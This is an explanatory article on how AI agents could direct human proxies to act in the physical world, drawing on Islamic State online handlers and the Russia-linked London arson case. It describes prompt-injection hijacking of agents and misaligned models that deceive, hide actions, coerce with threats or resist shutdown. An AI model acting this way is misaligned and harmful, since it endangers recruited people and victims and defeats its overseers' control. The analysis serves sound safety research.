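# How AI systems could use people to act in the physical world: threat models and documented cases

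## What it means for an AI system to act through people

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a browser, email or payments, and letting it work through many steps by itself. An agent with these tools still cannot carry a parcel or look inside a warehouse, but it can cause physical events if it gets people to act for it. Many people already take instructions from strangers online, for pay or for other reasons. Researchers in AI safety, security and criminal law have begun to treat this possibility as a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions.

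The idea is older than today's AI agents. In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asked readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet. Karnofsky thought such a population would be dangerous, partly because it could recruit allies here, and that the same holds for AI systems. Karnofsky therefore argued that AI systems' lack of bodies gives people little protection. The essay assumed that the AI systems were hostile and worked together, and left open why they would act this way.

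### What people supply

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that hire workers through gig platforms, points out that the agent gains the worker's senses as well as everything the worker can do, from driving a car to meeting someone face to face. The senses may matter as much as the physical abilities. *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (Bhatt) describes an agent that handles car insurance. It can open a claim, but it has to ask the driver to photograph the damage. One such observation can let the agent take many further steps.

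A person also has an identity, which gives them access that software lacks. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that an agent can "purchase physical presence" and so get around the technical limits on the software it runs in. This is a large part of why the subject is a concern for AI safety. A developer can cut an agent off from a network or a set of files, but that restriction does not apply to a person the agent has paid to walk into a building. Robots might one day do the same work. Zhu and Cai reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found that robots had worked within set bounds but had not yet been shown to work reliably in open settings without supervision.

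According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), security researchers have usually assumed that an attacker must look for accomplices on dark-web forums, over encrypted messaging or through personal contacts, which is slow and keeps operations small. That assumption looks weaker now that AI agents can hire people through a marketplace.

Software already directs a great deal of ordinary work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation from an AI agent to a human as a distinct case and cites ride-hailing and logistics, where algorithms assign jobs and set performance targets. Whether a machine's request to a person is dangerous depends on its purpose, which the person may not know.

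### Handlers and proxies

A human proxy is a person who carries out a physical act on the instructions of a distant party. That party is the handler, a term from espionage. The handler recruits, instructs and checks on the proxy, and pays or encourages them. A recruit is a human proxy whom a handler found and engaged online. An AI handler is an AI system that does some or all of a handler's work. For example, a human handler might use a model only to write the first messages or to translate.

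Proxies differ in what they know and why they go along. A witting proxy knows that the task is harmful and agrees to do it. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes recruiters hiring civilians for arson and vandalism on a "gig-economy" model. A man who takes money to burn down a warehouse is a witting proxy even if he doesn't know who is paying. He may also be a disposable agent, meaning someone with no formal tie to an intelligence service whom a handler hires for one or a few acts and abandons if the police catch him.

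A deceived or unwitting proxy does not know the real purpose of the task. Krook's example is an old English murder case, *Saunders & Archer*. Saunders gave his wife an apple he had poisoned, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. Lawyers call a person in her position an innocent agent. An AI agent could put people in that position by splitting a crime into small jobs that each look harmless. The distinction is less clear for a worker who suspects something and avoids asking, and Krook thinks courts might count such wilful ignorance as guilty knowledge.

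A coerced proxy acts out of fear. For example, a man might deliver a package because a stranger threatens to send his private photographs to his family. Language models can produce such threats. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair.

A deluded proxy acts on false beliefs that exchanges with the handler reinforce, whether or not anyone planned the deception. The British case of Jaswant Singh Chail comes close. In December 2021 Chail, who had a mental illness, told a Replika companion chatbot that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot answered with praise and reassurance. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and by Krook's account the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But the plan was Chail's own, and the chatbot did only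 a small part of a handler's work. In RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit*, the terrorism researcher Kenneth Yeo judges that the chatbot amplified beliefs Chail already held and was not their primary source.

Words like "deceive" need care when the handler is a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition applies whether or not the system is conscious.

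### Three routes

According to Krook, an AI agent could organise a crime because the user intends it, the model is misaligned, or an outsider interferes with the instructions.

The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately directs an AI system to a harmful end. Yeo worries about an extremist recruiter who uses agents to find vulnerable people, contact them under invented names and keep up a personal conversation with each, which has always taken recruiters a lot of work. He also writes that there is currently no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. The company that runs the model is well placed to notice misuse because the requests pass through its servers. It can refuse them, close the account, or report the user or conversation to the police or another authority. The company loses this advantage if the person downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware.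 The platforms that carry the messages, the payment companies and the recruits themselves then have to notice the misuse.

A misaligned model pursues aims or methods its developer and user did not intend. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and learns weeks later that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, using gig workers to establish the company and organise the meetings. The user, who wanted something legal, is a likely person to notice the scheme from the agent's messages or a card statement, and can stop it by cutting off the agent's money and accounts. The developer can do more, because a fault in a model will probably turn up in many copies of it and retraining may correct them all. The difficulty is that a misaligned system might, as Bengio and colleagues warn, give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown, in which case nobody can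 rely on its own account of its work.

A hijacked model is one that an outsider has turned against its user or operator. One method is prompt injection, in which the outsider hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives everything as text and has no dependable way to tell the user's request from instructions in the material. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains an instruction addressed to the agent, the agent may follow it. Bengio and colleagues call such attacks particularly difficult to defend against, because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

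The intent behind a hijacking is the attacker's, and the owner of the agent may never find out who that is. Bhatt explains that the attacker gains the agent's address book and its authority to contact the people in it, so an attacker could have the agent ask the owner's mother for the owner's Social Security number. People who trust the owner need little persuading, but they may also be the first to notice a problem if they call the owner about an odd request. The owner can then revoke the agent's access, though the hidden text stays where it was and other agents can still read it and be hijacked.

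All of these cases look the same to the proxy, who receives a message, a task and perhaps a payment. Investigators may also struggle to tell them apart. Krook considers a user who hides behind a false identity, and concludes that without the chat logs it is very unclear whether the agent did what the user wanted or deviated from it. The distinction matters for the remedy, because an arrest may end a case of misuse but does not fix a misaligned model.

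### The five stages of a handler's work

Whoever or whatever does it, a handler's work falls into five stages.

1. Finding people. A handler can advertise a task and wait, or pick out individuals and approach them. Yeo notes that an AI system would need accounts on social platforms for this, and would have to make a credible first contact.
2. Gaining agreement. Karnofsky's essay lists manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises as ways AI systems could win human help. Plain payment belongs on the list as well.
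3. Giving the task. The handler has to decide how much to spell out and how much to leave to the proxy's judgement. A proxy who knows the whole purpose can adapt when something goes wrong, but can also refuse, or tell the police.
4. Checking the result. Tomašev and colleagues rank tasks by how cheaply someone can verify them. A mathematical proof is at the easy end. A physical act in a distant city is much harder, unless it makes the news.
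5. Paying or keeping loyalty. A handler who needs a recruit only once has little reason to be honest. RUSI's analysts found several cases in which saboteurs received no money at all, according to Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. A handler who wants a second job from the same person has to pay, or offer something else that the person values.

Few cases show an AI system at work in all five. Chail's chatbot neither went looking for him nor set him a task.

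### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the handler's central difficulty the principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ, and the principal cannot fully see or control what the agent does. The terms are confusing here because when an AI agent hires a person, the AI agent is the principal and the person is the agent.

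*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the principal-agent problem. In adverse selection, or hidden information, the principal does not know before any agreement what sort of agent it is getting. For example, a recruit who sounds reliable may be a fantasist or a police informant. In moral hazard, or hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does after the agreement. A recruit can stage a photograph, do nothing else and collect the fee.

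Secret groups suffer badly from both. Researchers at the US Military Academy studied al-Qaeda in these terms in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Harmony and Disharmony* (2006). In a passage that appears in *The Emergent Field of War and Economics*, on Adam Shostack's blog, they say that problems arise when leaders (the principals) have to delegate to members (the agents) whose preferences differ from their own, and can neither monitor them perfectly nor punish them with certainty.

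*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) presents a small mathematical model of this. A leader knows the politically ideal target, θ. The operative does not know θ and would prefer θ − d, where d measures how far the two disagree. The leader can send a message about θ, which tells the operative more but raises the chance that the government identifies them. When d is large, the leader's messages are harder to believe, so sending them gives the leader less control. Shapiro calls this a fundamental tradeoff between security and control, and uses it to explain why captured documents contain so much ordinary paperwork. Al-Qaeda units in Africa in the early 1990s, for example, had to file detailed expense reports.

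Shapiro found that gaps in information do the most damage when leaders are far from the people who act for them. During the Islamist revolt in Syria from 1979 to 1982, local cells repeatedly carried out attacks that leaders outside the country opposed, because the leaders knew more about the wider political situation. A handler who knows a recruit only through a phone is in an even weaker position. Most of the evidence that the job was done comes from the recruit. The handler can punish the recruit only by withholding money or making threats, and every message that might improve control adds to the record that police can later read. But distance also keeps the handler out of reach when police arrest the recruit, which is presumably why handlers accept these drawbacks.

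With an AI handler, the problem can occur twice, because a criminal user relies on an AI system that may refuse or misreport, and the AI system relies on a human proxy who may do the same. Misalignment and hijacking are failures between the user and the AI system. The same failures that occur between human handlers and their proxies can also occur between the AI system and its proxy.

### What the human cases can and cannot show

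Human handlers have left a long record of how directing people to act on their behalf works and fails. They include the "virtual entrepreneurs", Islamic State members who encouraged or directed attackers abroad through online contact, the recruiters behind Russia-linked sabotage in Europe, and people who direct teenagers in Scandinavia to commit violence. These handlers worked remotely, as an AI system would have to, so their cases can show whether messages and money are enough to produce a physical act, and at which stage remote direction tends to fail. The comparison is imperfect because many of the handlers could draw on an organisation's name, funds and contacts, and because court records mostly cover the plots that police uncovered.

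The human cases cannot show whether an AI system would attempt any of this. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an AI system to escape human control: it must have the capability, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Human cases provide a lot of evidence about opportunity and some about which capabilities the work requires. In misuse and hijacking, a human supplies the harmful aim, so propensity means whether the model complies. In a misaligned model, the harmful aim or method would have to arise in the model itself, and records of human crime cannot show whether that would happen. The evidence has to come from tests of AI systems and from incidents such as the one in July 2026, when an AI agent tried to deceive a software maintainer during testing.

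## Islamic State members who coached attackers online, 2014 to 2017

Islamic State, the jihadist group that took over large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, attacked countries far from its territory in several ways. It published propaganda in the hope that sympathisers would act by themselves, and it trained foreign volunteers in Syria and sent them home. From 2014 some of its members also coached attackers abroad through private messages. The group relied more on this coaching as its enemies closed off the border between Syria and Turkey. Cragin and Weil (2018) argue in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* that the group's leaders turned to remote planners because they could no longer easily send fighters back to the West.

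Researchers have several names for these handlers. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Madeleine Blackman called them "virtual planners" in War on the Rocks in January 2017, and noted that most of the supporters these planners worked with had never met them. John Mueller, a political scientist who doubts that they were much of a threat, calls them "cybercoaches". The Australian researcher Andrew Zammit explains on the VOX-Pol blog that a broader term, "virtual entrepreneur", reflects the other things these men did online, such as advising people on how to travel to Syria.

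### Counting the plots

The main American evidence comes from Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens's *The Reach of ISIS's Virtual Entrepreneurs into the United States* (2017) and the longer study it summarises. Their research programme at George Washington University had followed more than 115 criminal cases against American supporters of Islamic State. They read the court filings and interviewed police, lawyers and reporters, looking for digital contact between the plotters and a virtual entrepreneur. They counted 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between 1 March 2014 and 1 March 2017. At least eight of these, or 21 percent, involved such contact.

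The threshold for counting a plot is low, since it includes cases where the handler chose the victim and cases where he only approved of the plan. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens sorted the exchanges into "direct plotting" and "encouragement and facilitation", but they warned that the handlers' involvement was too fluid to classify precisely. The 21 percent therefore measures the share of plots that involved contact with a handler, and the share that a handler controlled must be smaller.

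They also give a total of 14 cases and 19 people, which adds to the eight plots six cases that were not domestic plots, such as those of people whom a handler helped travel to Syria. The 14 cases are thus not a share of the 38 plots. Thirteen people took part in the eight plots, three of whom died during an attack or an attempted arrest, and each of the other six cases involved one person. The division between plots and other cases is debatable. The case of Jalil Aziz of Pennsylvania is counted among the eight plots, although his main work seems to have been putting would-be fighters in touch with handlers in Syria.

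Counts from elsewhere are higher but no more certain. In Europe, another group of researchers found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots between 2014 and October 2016. Zammit points out that three of the 19 included people who had already fought abroad, which leaves 16. He estimates that between a fifth and a half of all Islamic State plots involved online instruction, depending on the region. He also had to drop one Australian plot from his own count after the sentencing, when it emerged that both of the plotter's overseas contacts were undercover police officers.

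### What the handlers did

The best known of these coaches was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who went to Syria while on bail. He belonged to a group of about a dozen English speakers in Raqqa whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". According to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, Hussain had an almost cult-like following among Western sympathisers because he had done what he urged others to do. An AI handler would have to fake the authority he gained from being in Syria, or work without it.

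Much of the handlers' work was encouragement. Munther Omar Saleh, a young New Yorker, asked Hussain whether a friend was allowed to die while attacking the police. Hussain said yes and asked for a video. Handlers also made introductions. Raphael Hostey, another British member of the Legion, helped Americans who wanted to reach Syria.

Sometimes a handler went further and chose the kind of attack, or the victim. Munir Abdulkader of Ohio at first wanted to travel to Syria. Hussain steered him towards an attack at home, gave him the name and address of a soldier to kill, and later suggested a police station as a target. Abdulkader asked Hussain practical questions as they came up. But Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota refused when Hussain and Reyaad Khan asked him to carry out an attack in 2014.

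Several handlers asked recruits to record a video pledging allegiance before they attacked. The handlers' instructions were so similar that Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens suspected a common script, but could not establish that the handlers were sharing instructions with each other. The videos let Islamic State claim attacks even when it had contributed almost nothing to them.

These recruits acted mainly out of belief, which made a handler's job easier. Many were already looking for someone to guide them, and a handler could promise them paradise or membership for free. Shared belief also reduces the disagreement that, in Shapiro's model, weakens a leader's control. But believers tended to announce themselves on open social media, where the FBI could find them as easily as a handler could.

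### Garland

On 3 May 2015 Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi drove from Arizona to Garland, Texas, to attack a contest for cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad.

Simpson already supported the jihadist cause, so no handler had to persuade him. He had tried to join al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, in 2009, before Islamic State rose to prominence. In late 2014 he exchanged private messages on Twitter with Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, known as Miski, an American in Somalia who supported Islamic State. They discussed dreams and martyrdom, and Miski hinted that something better than emigration awaited him. Simpson was also in touch with Hussain.

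It is less clear whether anyone told the two men to attack. About a week beforehand, Simpson complained about the contest on Twitter, and Miski repeated the message and publicly urged Americans to act. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens found no clear evidence that Hussain was directly involved in the plot. A prosecutor in the Abdulkader case said that Hussain had boasted of directing it, but a handler has reason to exaggerate to a recruit. The best evidence may be in encrypted messages. The FBI's director said that one of the gunmen exchanged 109 of them with a terrorist overseas on the day of the attack, and that the bureau could not open them.

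Hussain could learn the result from the news, so he did not need a private report. Islamic State claimed the attack two days later. There is no record of any payment. The plot failed at the last step, and the 109 messages, whatever they contained, did not make the gunmen more effective. The two men wounded one security guard in the ankle before a police officer with a pistol shot them both, within about 15 seconds of their opening fire.

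An undercover FBI agent had also been writing to at least one of the gunmen, and a few days earlier had urged an attack with the words "Tear up Texas". The US government argued that this was not incitement. Either way, both the agent and the handlers encouraged the gunmen, so it is harder to say how much the handlers added.

### Lutchman

In December 2015, Emanuel Lutchman of Rochester, New York, found his handler through contact details in one of the Islamic State's online documents. The handler, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, was an Islamic State member in Syria who also called himself Abu Issa al-Amriki. Lutchman wanted to go abroad and join the group, but al-Sudani told him to do what he could in the United States for the time being. According to the plea agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Lutchman planned his attack partly to prove himself and so gain membership when he later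 travelled. Al-Sudani would have had to grant that reward only if Lutchman survived and reached him.

Al-Sudani chose New Year's Eve as the date and discussed possible targets with Lutchman on 27 December. Lutchman settled on a restaurant in Rochester the next day and planned to use knives and a machete. He had three accomplices, whom he called brothers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had told all three in detail about his conversations with al-Sudani, and they were all cooperating with the FBI.

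Al-Sudani had little way to check on his recruit beyond Lutchman's messages and the video he had asked for. Lutchman recorded the video on 30 December, and the FBI arrested him immediately afterwards. He later received a 20-year sentence.

Lutchman was a poor recruit for al-Sudani. He was mentally ill, had apparently stopped taking his medication, and had spent most of the previous ten years in prison. He had no job and no money, so the informants provided $40 for the machete and other supplies. This was a case of adverse selection, and it was worse because al-Sudani had not really screened anyone.

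A few months later, the same handler introduced another recruit, a former National Guardsman named Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, to a trusted contact in the United States who turned out to be an FBI informant.

### Elshinawy

The case of Mohamed Elshinawy, an American citizen in Maryland, is unusual because Islamic State paid him. Aaron Zelin, an expert witness for the government, knew of no other case in the United States in which the group had given an individual money for an attack. Judge Ellen Hollander of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set out the evidence in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2018).

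Tamer Elkhodary, a childhood friend who had joined Islamic State, recruited Elshinawy. By March 2014, Elkhodary was urging him on Facebook to take up jihad. Elshinawy pledged allegiance in February 2015 and at first planned to move to Syria. In March, Elkhodary put him in touch with someone else in Syria through the encrypted messaging app Telegram. Nobody has identified this second handler, and investigators recovered none of the Telegram messages, so little is known about what the handler asked for.

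The surviving evidence suggests that Elshinawy's task was very loosely defined. He told the FBI that his contact wanted anything destructive, anywhere in the United States. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and terrorism expert who testified for the defence, said that the two had discussed several targets but never chosen one. Elshinawy still received about $8,700 in six transfers between March and June 2015.

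The handlers paid first and had little way of checking what they got in return. In the surviving chats, Elshinawy assured Elkhodary that he was not behind on anything. Elshinawy spent at least $1,350 on phones, a laptop and other communications equipment, and bought personal items such as furniture with some of the money. He also turned almost $3,000 into cash that investigators could not trace.

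The FBI noticed him after he received $1,000 by wire from Egypt, according to WTOP (2018), a Washington news station. Fox Business' *American Pleads Guilty to Using eBay to Fund Terrorism* reports that agents then spent months following him and examining his transactions to find the rest of the money. When they first interviewed him, in July 2015, he admitted taking money but understated the amount and said he had only wanted to cheat Islamic State. They arrested him that December, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Providing Material Support*.

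Judge Hollander did not believe Elshinawy's story about cheating the group, and concluded that he had meant to carry out an attack. Even Sageman agreed that Elshinawy had been dedicated to an attack for about two and a half months, but thought he had given up the plan before the FBI came. Hollander pointed out that Elshinawy kept viewing Islamic State material afterwards. A handler in Syria would have found it at least as hard as the court did to tell a cautious believer from a man living off the money. Elshinawy cut off contact after the first FBI interview, and Elkhodary was still trying to reach him through his brother at the end of August.

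### The Sydney aircraft plot

The last plot, in 2017, was also the most closely directed. Two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, tried to put a bomb on an Etihad flight that was due to carry 400 passengers. *Operation Silves* (Zammit 2020) reconstructs the plot from their trials.

A third brother, Tarek Khayat, was an Islamic State fighter in Raqqa. In January 2017 he contacted the other two in Sydney and connected them with a man whom the Australian courts called only "the Controller". Danish journalists identified this man as Basil Hassan, a trained engineer from Denmark. Because the recruits were Tarek's family, the handlers knew from the start that they were sincere. The Sydney brothers were also older than most of the group's Australian supporters and had practical skills, and the security services were not watching them closely.

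The handlers did not rely on these skills alone. An Islamic State member in Turkey sent the brothers a partly built bomb by air mail, and Hassan guided Khaled through completing it. Khaled photographed each step and sent the pictures back for comment. At the same time, he was working on a second plan, for a device to release poison gas.

The brothers tried to get the bomb on board through a human proxy of their own, their estranged brother Amer Khayat, who knew nothing about the plot. Amer was due to fly to Lebanon on 15 July, and they gave him extra luggage to take to the family. At the airport, a check-in agent told him that his hand luggage was over the weight limit. Khaled, who was with him, became nervous and took the bomb out of the bag, and Amer flew without it.

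Khaled then lied to Hassan, claiming that Amer had returned the luggage of his own accord and that Khaled had found out only later. The judge thought Khaled had acted to protect himself. Khaled shared the handlers' beliefs and was the brother of one of them, but he still lied when his own safety was at stake. For months he had sent photographs of everything that went well, but Hassan had no independent way to check his account of the failure.

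On 26 July a foreign intelligence service warned Australia about the brothers, whose plot had gone unnoticed there for six months. Police arrested them three days later, about an hour after Khaled sent Hassan pictures of a failed attempt to mix the chemicals for the second plan. Khaled received 40 years in prison and Mahmoud 36. Police tested a replica of the bomb at several airports and screening caught it every time, so the bomb would probably not have reached the aircraft. Amer was arguably the plotters' first victim, because he faced the death penalty at trial in Lebanon and the court did not acquit him until September 2019.

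### How dangerous were they?

In October 2017, Mueller judged that online coaching was not very effective. He described the typical recruit as "naïve, voluble, incautious, gullible, incapable, and/or troubled", and argued that a coach who never meets his recruits can neither see these faults nor correct them. The coaches also did not know the places they were sending people into, and they often gave bad advice. In one Indian plot, they spent 17 months on a small group of sympathisers and supplied them with two rusty pistols and unusable bullets. They also directed the group to an instructional video on making explosives, but the group failed to make any. Mueller counted seven American plots, in which only attackers died. In Europe he found one killing in which coaching clearly mattered, the murder of an elderly priest in Normandy in 2016.

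He also argued that the internet helped the police more than the plotters. Two strangers can encrypt their messages once they are in contact, but they usually have to find each other in the open first. In five of the seven American plots, the recruit had met at least one FBI informant or undercover agent as well as a handler.

Those informants complicate the evidence, because in several plots the FBI or its sources supplied something the recruit lacked. Lutchman got $40, and an undercover employee sent a silencer to Justin Sullivan, an 18-year-old in North Carolina. These plots may look more advanced in court than they would have been with only a handler's help. Recruits could still be dangerous. Sullivan had already murdered a neighbour, though nobody has fully established why. Two others, Usaamah Rahim in Boston and Fareed Mumuni in New York, attacked officers with knives, and both had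 been following Hussain's advice on what to do if the authorities came for them.

Larger counts mostly support Mueller on the rate of failure. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning*, counted 57 virtually directed Islamic State plots between 2014 and 2020 and judged that 89 percent of them failed. Most of the successful plots used simple means such as knives and vehicles. Zammit reports that Cragin and Weil found remotely planned plots less likely to kill than either centrally organised plots or plots by people acting without any direction. Contact with a handler may have exposed recruits to the police, or the people who sought out a handler may have been the least able to manage without one.

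The argument for concern is that a handler needs only a phone and some time, and loses little when the police arrest a recruit. Of the 57 plots Dass examined, 89 percent failed, but about six succeeded. One remotely guided attack killed four people in Jakarta in January 2016, and Dass reports that two planners used messaging apps to guide the man who carried out the Stockholm attack in 2017.

Handlers can also learn. Valens Global's *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021) counters the argument from incompetence by describing four stages in a violent group's use of a new consumer technology. The group first uses it badly, then improves as the companies behind the technology improve it, then has a sudden run of success, and finally meets an organised response. On this view, the failures up to 2017 are to be expected in the early stages.

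The Sydney plot is the best evidence that handlers were learning, because they dealt with two of Mueller's complaints by choosing reliable recruits and supplying most of the bomb. These improvements depended on a family tie and a supporter in Turkey who could post a parcel, not on better coaching, and most handlers working only by phone had nothing comparable. Zammit regards the plot as an outlier. On the record up to 2017, Mueller was closer to the truth about what messages alone could achieve, although the number of plots shows that messages alone could persuade people to attempt attacks.

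### Decline after 2016

The practice shrank but did not end. Dass finds that the number of plots fell sharply after 2016 and gives two reasons. The first is that airstrikes killed most of the prominent planners between 2015 and 2017, including Hussain in August 2015 and al-Sudani in April 2016. The second is that the group had lost most of its territory by about 2018, and with it much of its glamour. Raqqa, where Hassan and Tarek Khayat had worked, fell less than three months after the Sydney arrests. Zammit adds that social media companies removed the group's accounts and that governments attacked its online operations, including through a Europol campaign against its Telegram channels in November 2019.

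All of this happened within a few years, so nobody can say with confidence which part mattered most. The loss of territory was probably not decisive by itself. Zammit had doubted it would matter much, because people in Somalia, Libya and Britain had already directed or encouraged plotters from a distance. Later cases partly support his view. A handler in the Philippines directed a planned truck attack in Britain, and one in Iraq gave instructions to a 16-year-old in Germany whom police arrested in 2021.

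Dass traces the method's more recent use largely to IS-K, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. In March 2024 four men killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow, apparently with guidance over Telegram. They also seem to have had help from a network in Dagestan, so the attack was not purely remote. In a video of his interrogation, one of the attackers said that an online preacher had contacted him on Telegram and offered him money to take part.

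## Russia-linked sabotage by people recruited online, 2022 to 2026

The handlers behind a series of fires and acts of vandalism in Europe since 2022 have worked mostly with people who wanted money, whereas Islamic State's handlers worked mostly with people who already believed in the cause. Western officials blame Russia for the campaign, and Russia denies responsibility. A British case that came to trial in 2026 provides an unusually detailed record of how one of these handlers worked, because police recovered hundreds of messages between the handler and the recruit.

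### Three fires in north London

In September 2024 Roman Lavrynovych, a 20-year-old Ukrainian in London, was looking for "any job" in Telegram chats where Ukrainians in Britain went to find work. An advertisement in the same chats offered £500 for printing and putting up 40 leaflets, according to *The Starmer arson plot* (Davis, 2026), an investigation for the campaign group HOPE not hate. Lavrynovych replied and saved the contact in his phone as "EL Money".

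His first posters promoted "Direct Action", a network of Telegram channels that posed as a British far-right group. Another poster, made to look like the work of Hindus, was meant for Southall, a part of London with large Hindu, Sikh and Muslim communities. Lavrynovych sent the handler photographs as proof. Davis reports that the handler then used images of the Southall poster to stir up anger in British Muslim Facebook groups, under a false name and with what seems to be AI-generated narration. Lavrynovych may not have known that his photographs were used this way.

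The jobs escalated gradually from posters to graffiti and then to spraying black paint on vehicles, for which the handler offered £500 a car. When an online acquaintance warned Lavrynovych that there must be a catch, he answered that nobody in England cared. The Moscow Times' *You attacked the home of a very high-ranking individual* reports these exchanges, drawing on material from the trial. Lavrynovych's two co-defendants, Stanislav Carpiuc and Petro Pochynok, joined later, through personal contact.

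In May 2025 the handler wanted a Toyota burned. The Moscow Times puts the price at £2,000, while CFJC Today reports that Lavrynovych hoped for £3,000 in cryptocurrency to pay for his father's medical treatment. He told the jury that he had refused at first, and that El Money then said they knew where he lived and that it "might be dangerous", according to Vibe 107.6's *Sir Keir Starmer arson trial hears Ukrainian 'did a bad job'*. At the opening of the trial, the prosecution had argued that more than 300 messages over seven months showed a good working relationship and a man who acted for money, Henrys reported in *Arson attacks on Starmer property 'plotted by Russian-speaking 'El Money' contact'*. The judge, Neil Garnham, called Lavrynovych "easily bought" and did not list any threats among the mitigating features.

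The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* (2026) describe what happened next. Carpiuc knew the plan and declined to take part in burning the car, but he put Lavrynovych in touch with Pochynok, who agreed to help without knowing what the job was. In the early hours of 8 May, Lavrynovych set the car alight and handed Pochynok his phone, because El Money would pay only for a film of the burning car. Pochynok realised what was happening, filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran away. The handler was unhappy with the film and sent Lavrynovych back the next day to record more. By then the car had gone, and Lavrynovych received nothing.

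Pochynok was an unwitting proxy who stopped helping as soon as he understood the task. The jury acquitted him. A handler who hides the purpose of a job can recruit someone who might otherwise refuse, but that person may quit partway through after learning the purpose.

Lavrynovych accepted the next offer anyway. On 11 May he set fire to the front door of a house nearby, and the person inside had to escape onto the roof. The following night he did the same at a house owned by Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. Starmer had moved to Downing Street, but his sister-in-law's family was asleep upstairs. The fire brigade arrived quickly and nobody was hurt. Starmer had also once owned the car, and had been a director of the company that managed the first house.

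The second video was no better than the first. It was dark and mostly recorded the sound of matches, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). But El Money could also check the news. After one of the fires, the handler complained that there was "not a single article" about it. When coverage appeared, El Money promised that the cryptocurrency would follow. A recruit can stage a video much more easily than a news report, so press coverage gave the handler fairly independent proof. Coverage was probably also the purpose of the attacks, since they did little damage.

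El Money told Lavrynovych only after the last fire that he had attacked the home of someone very important. The handler told him to destroy evidence, leave London and get back in touch a week later. The Moscow Times suggests that this contact was meant to show whether the police had caught him. The police arrested him within hours, on 13 May. Detectives had linked him to the scenes through CCTV, and a shop's cameras had recorded him buying white spirit, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026). They caught Carpiuc four days later in the departure lounge at Luton Airport.

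El Money directed the work from a distance through messages that became a large part of the prosecution's evidence. This is the tradeoff between security and control that Shapiro described in terrorist groups, except that here the recruits faced nearly all the consequences. Lavrynovych received seven years in prison and Carpiuc two. The judge found that nobody had planned three fires at the outset and that the plan had grown with El Money's requests. He called Lavrynovych "a useful idiot" and noted that he had low intellectual functioning and at times could not afford to feed himself properly.

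Lavrynovych said he did not know who Starmer was, and the judge accepted that he neither knew nor cared whose car he was burning. He falls between a witting and an unwitting proxy, because he knew he was committing arson but did not know its purpose.

### Who was El Money?

The trial did not establish whether the Russian state was behind the arson attacks. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026) explains that the case did not depend on a political motive, or on whether the defendants knew of the link to the prime minister. The judge told the jury not to speculate about El Money. Prosecutors brought no charges under the National Security Act, a 2023 law against state threats, so they did not have to present evidence of Russian state involvement. The court did establish that at least one person, writing in Russian, instructed Lavrynovych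 over Telegram and promised him money. Lavrynovych testified that he thought several people, including a woman, ran the account.

The method let El Money stay remote and anonymous, which made it attractive and also made El Money hard to catch. The handler never met the recruits or gave them a real name, so they had little to tell the police. Dominic Murphy, who oversaw the early investigation before retiring in March 2026, told the Associated Press that the evidence showed El Money was "likely to be in Russia". An arrest there would depend on the Russian authorities.

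Murphy also said that the methods closely resembled those of Russian intelligence services in Britain, and that such plots often have senior approval. Helen Flanagan, the head of counter-terrorism policing in London, said that police had seen no evidence of a state-backed attack on the prime minister, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian man found guilty of setting UK PM Starmer's property on fire* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because Flanagan was describing the evidence police had gathered and Murphy was judging how well the case fitted a pattern. Murphy pointed out that intelligence agencies sometimes have material they cannot show a jury without revealing how they got it.

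Journalists have gone further than the police in linking the arson to Russia. A Financial Times investigation used Telegram archives, cryptocurrency wallets and court evidence to place El Money in Russia, according to The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*. The BBC reported evidence that a young Russian diplomat had recruited the two men, according to Semafor's *Russia likely culprit in UK arson attacks* (2026). HOPE not hate, which worked with the BBC, is less sure who the person was. Davis writes that who ran the account may never be known, although a petition on the same page states as fact that the arsonists took orders from Russia.

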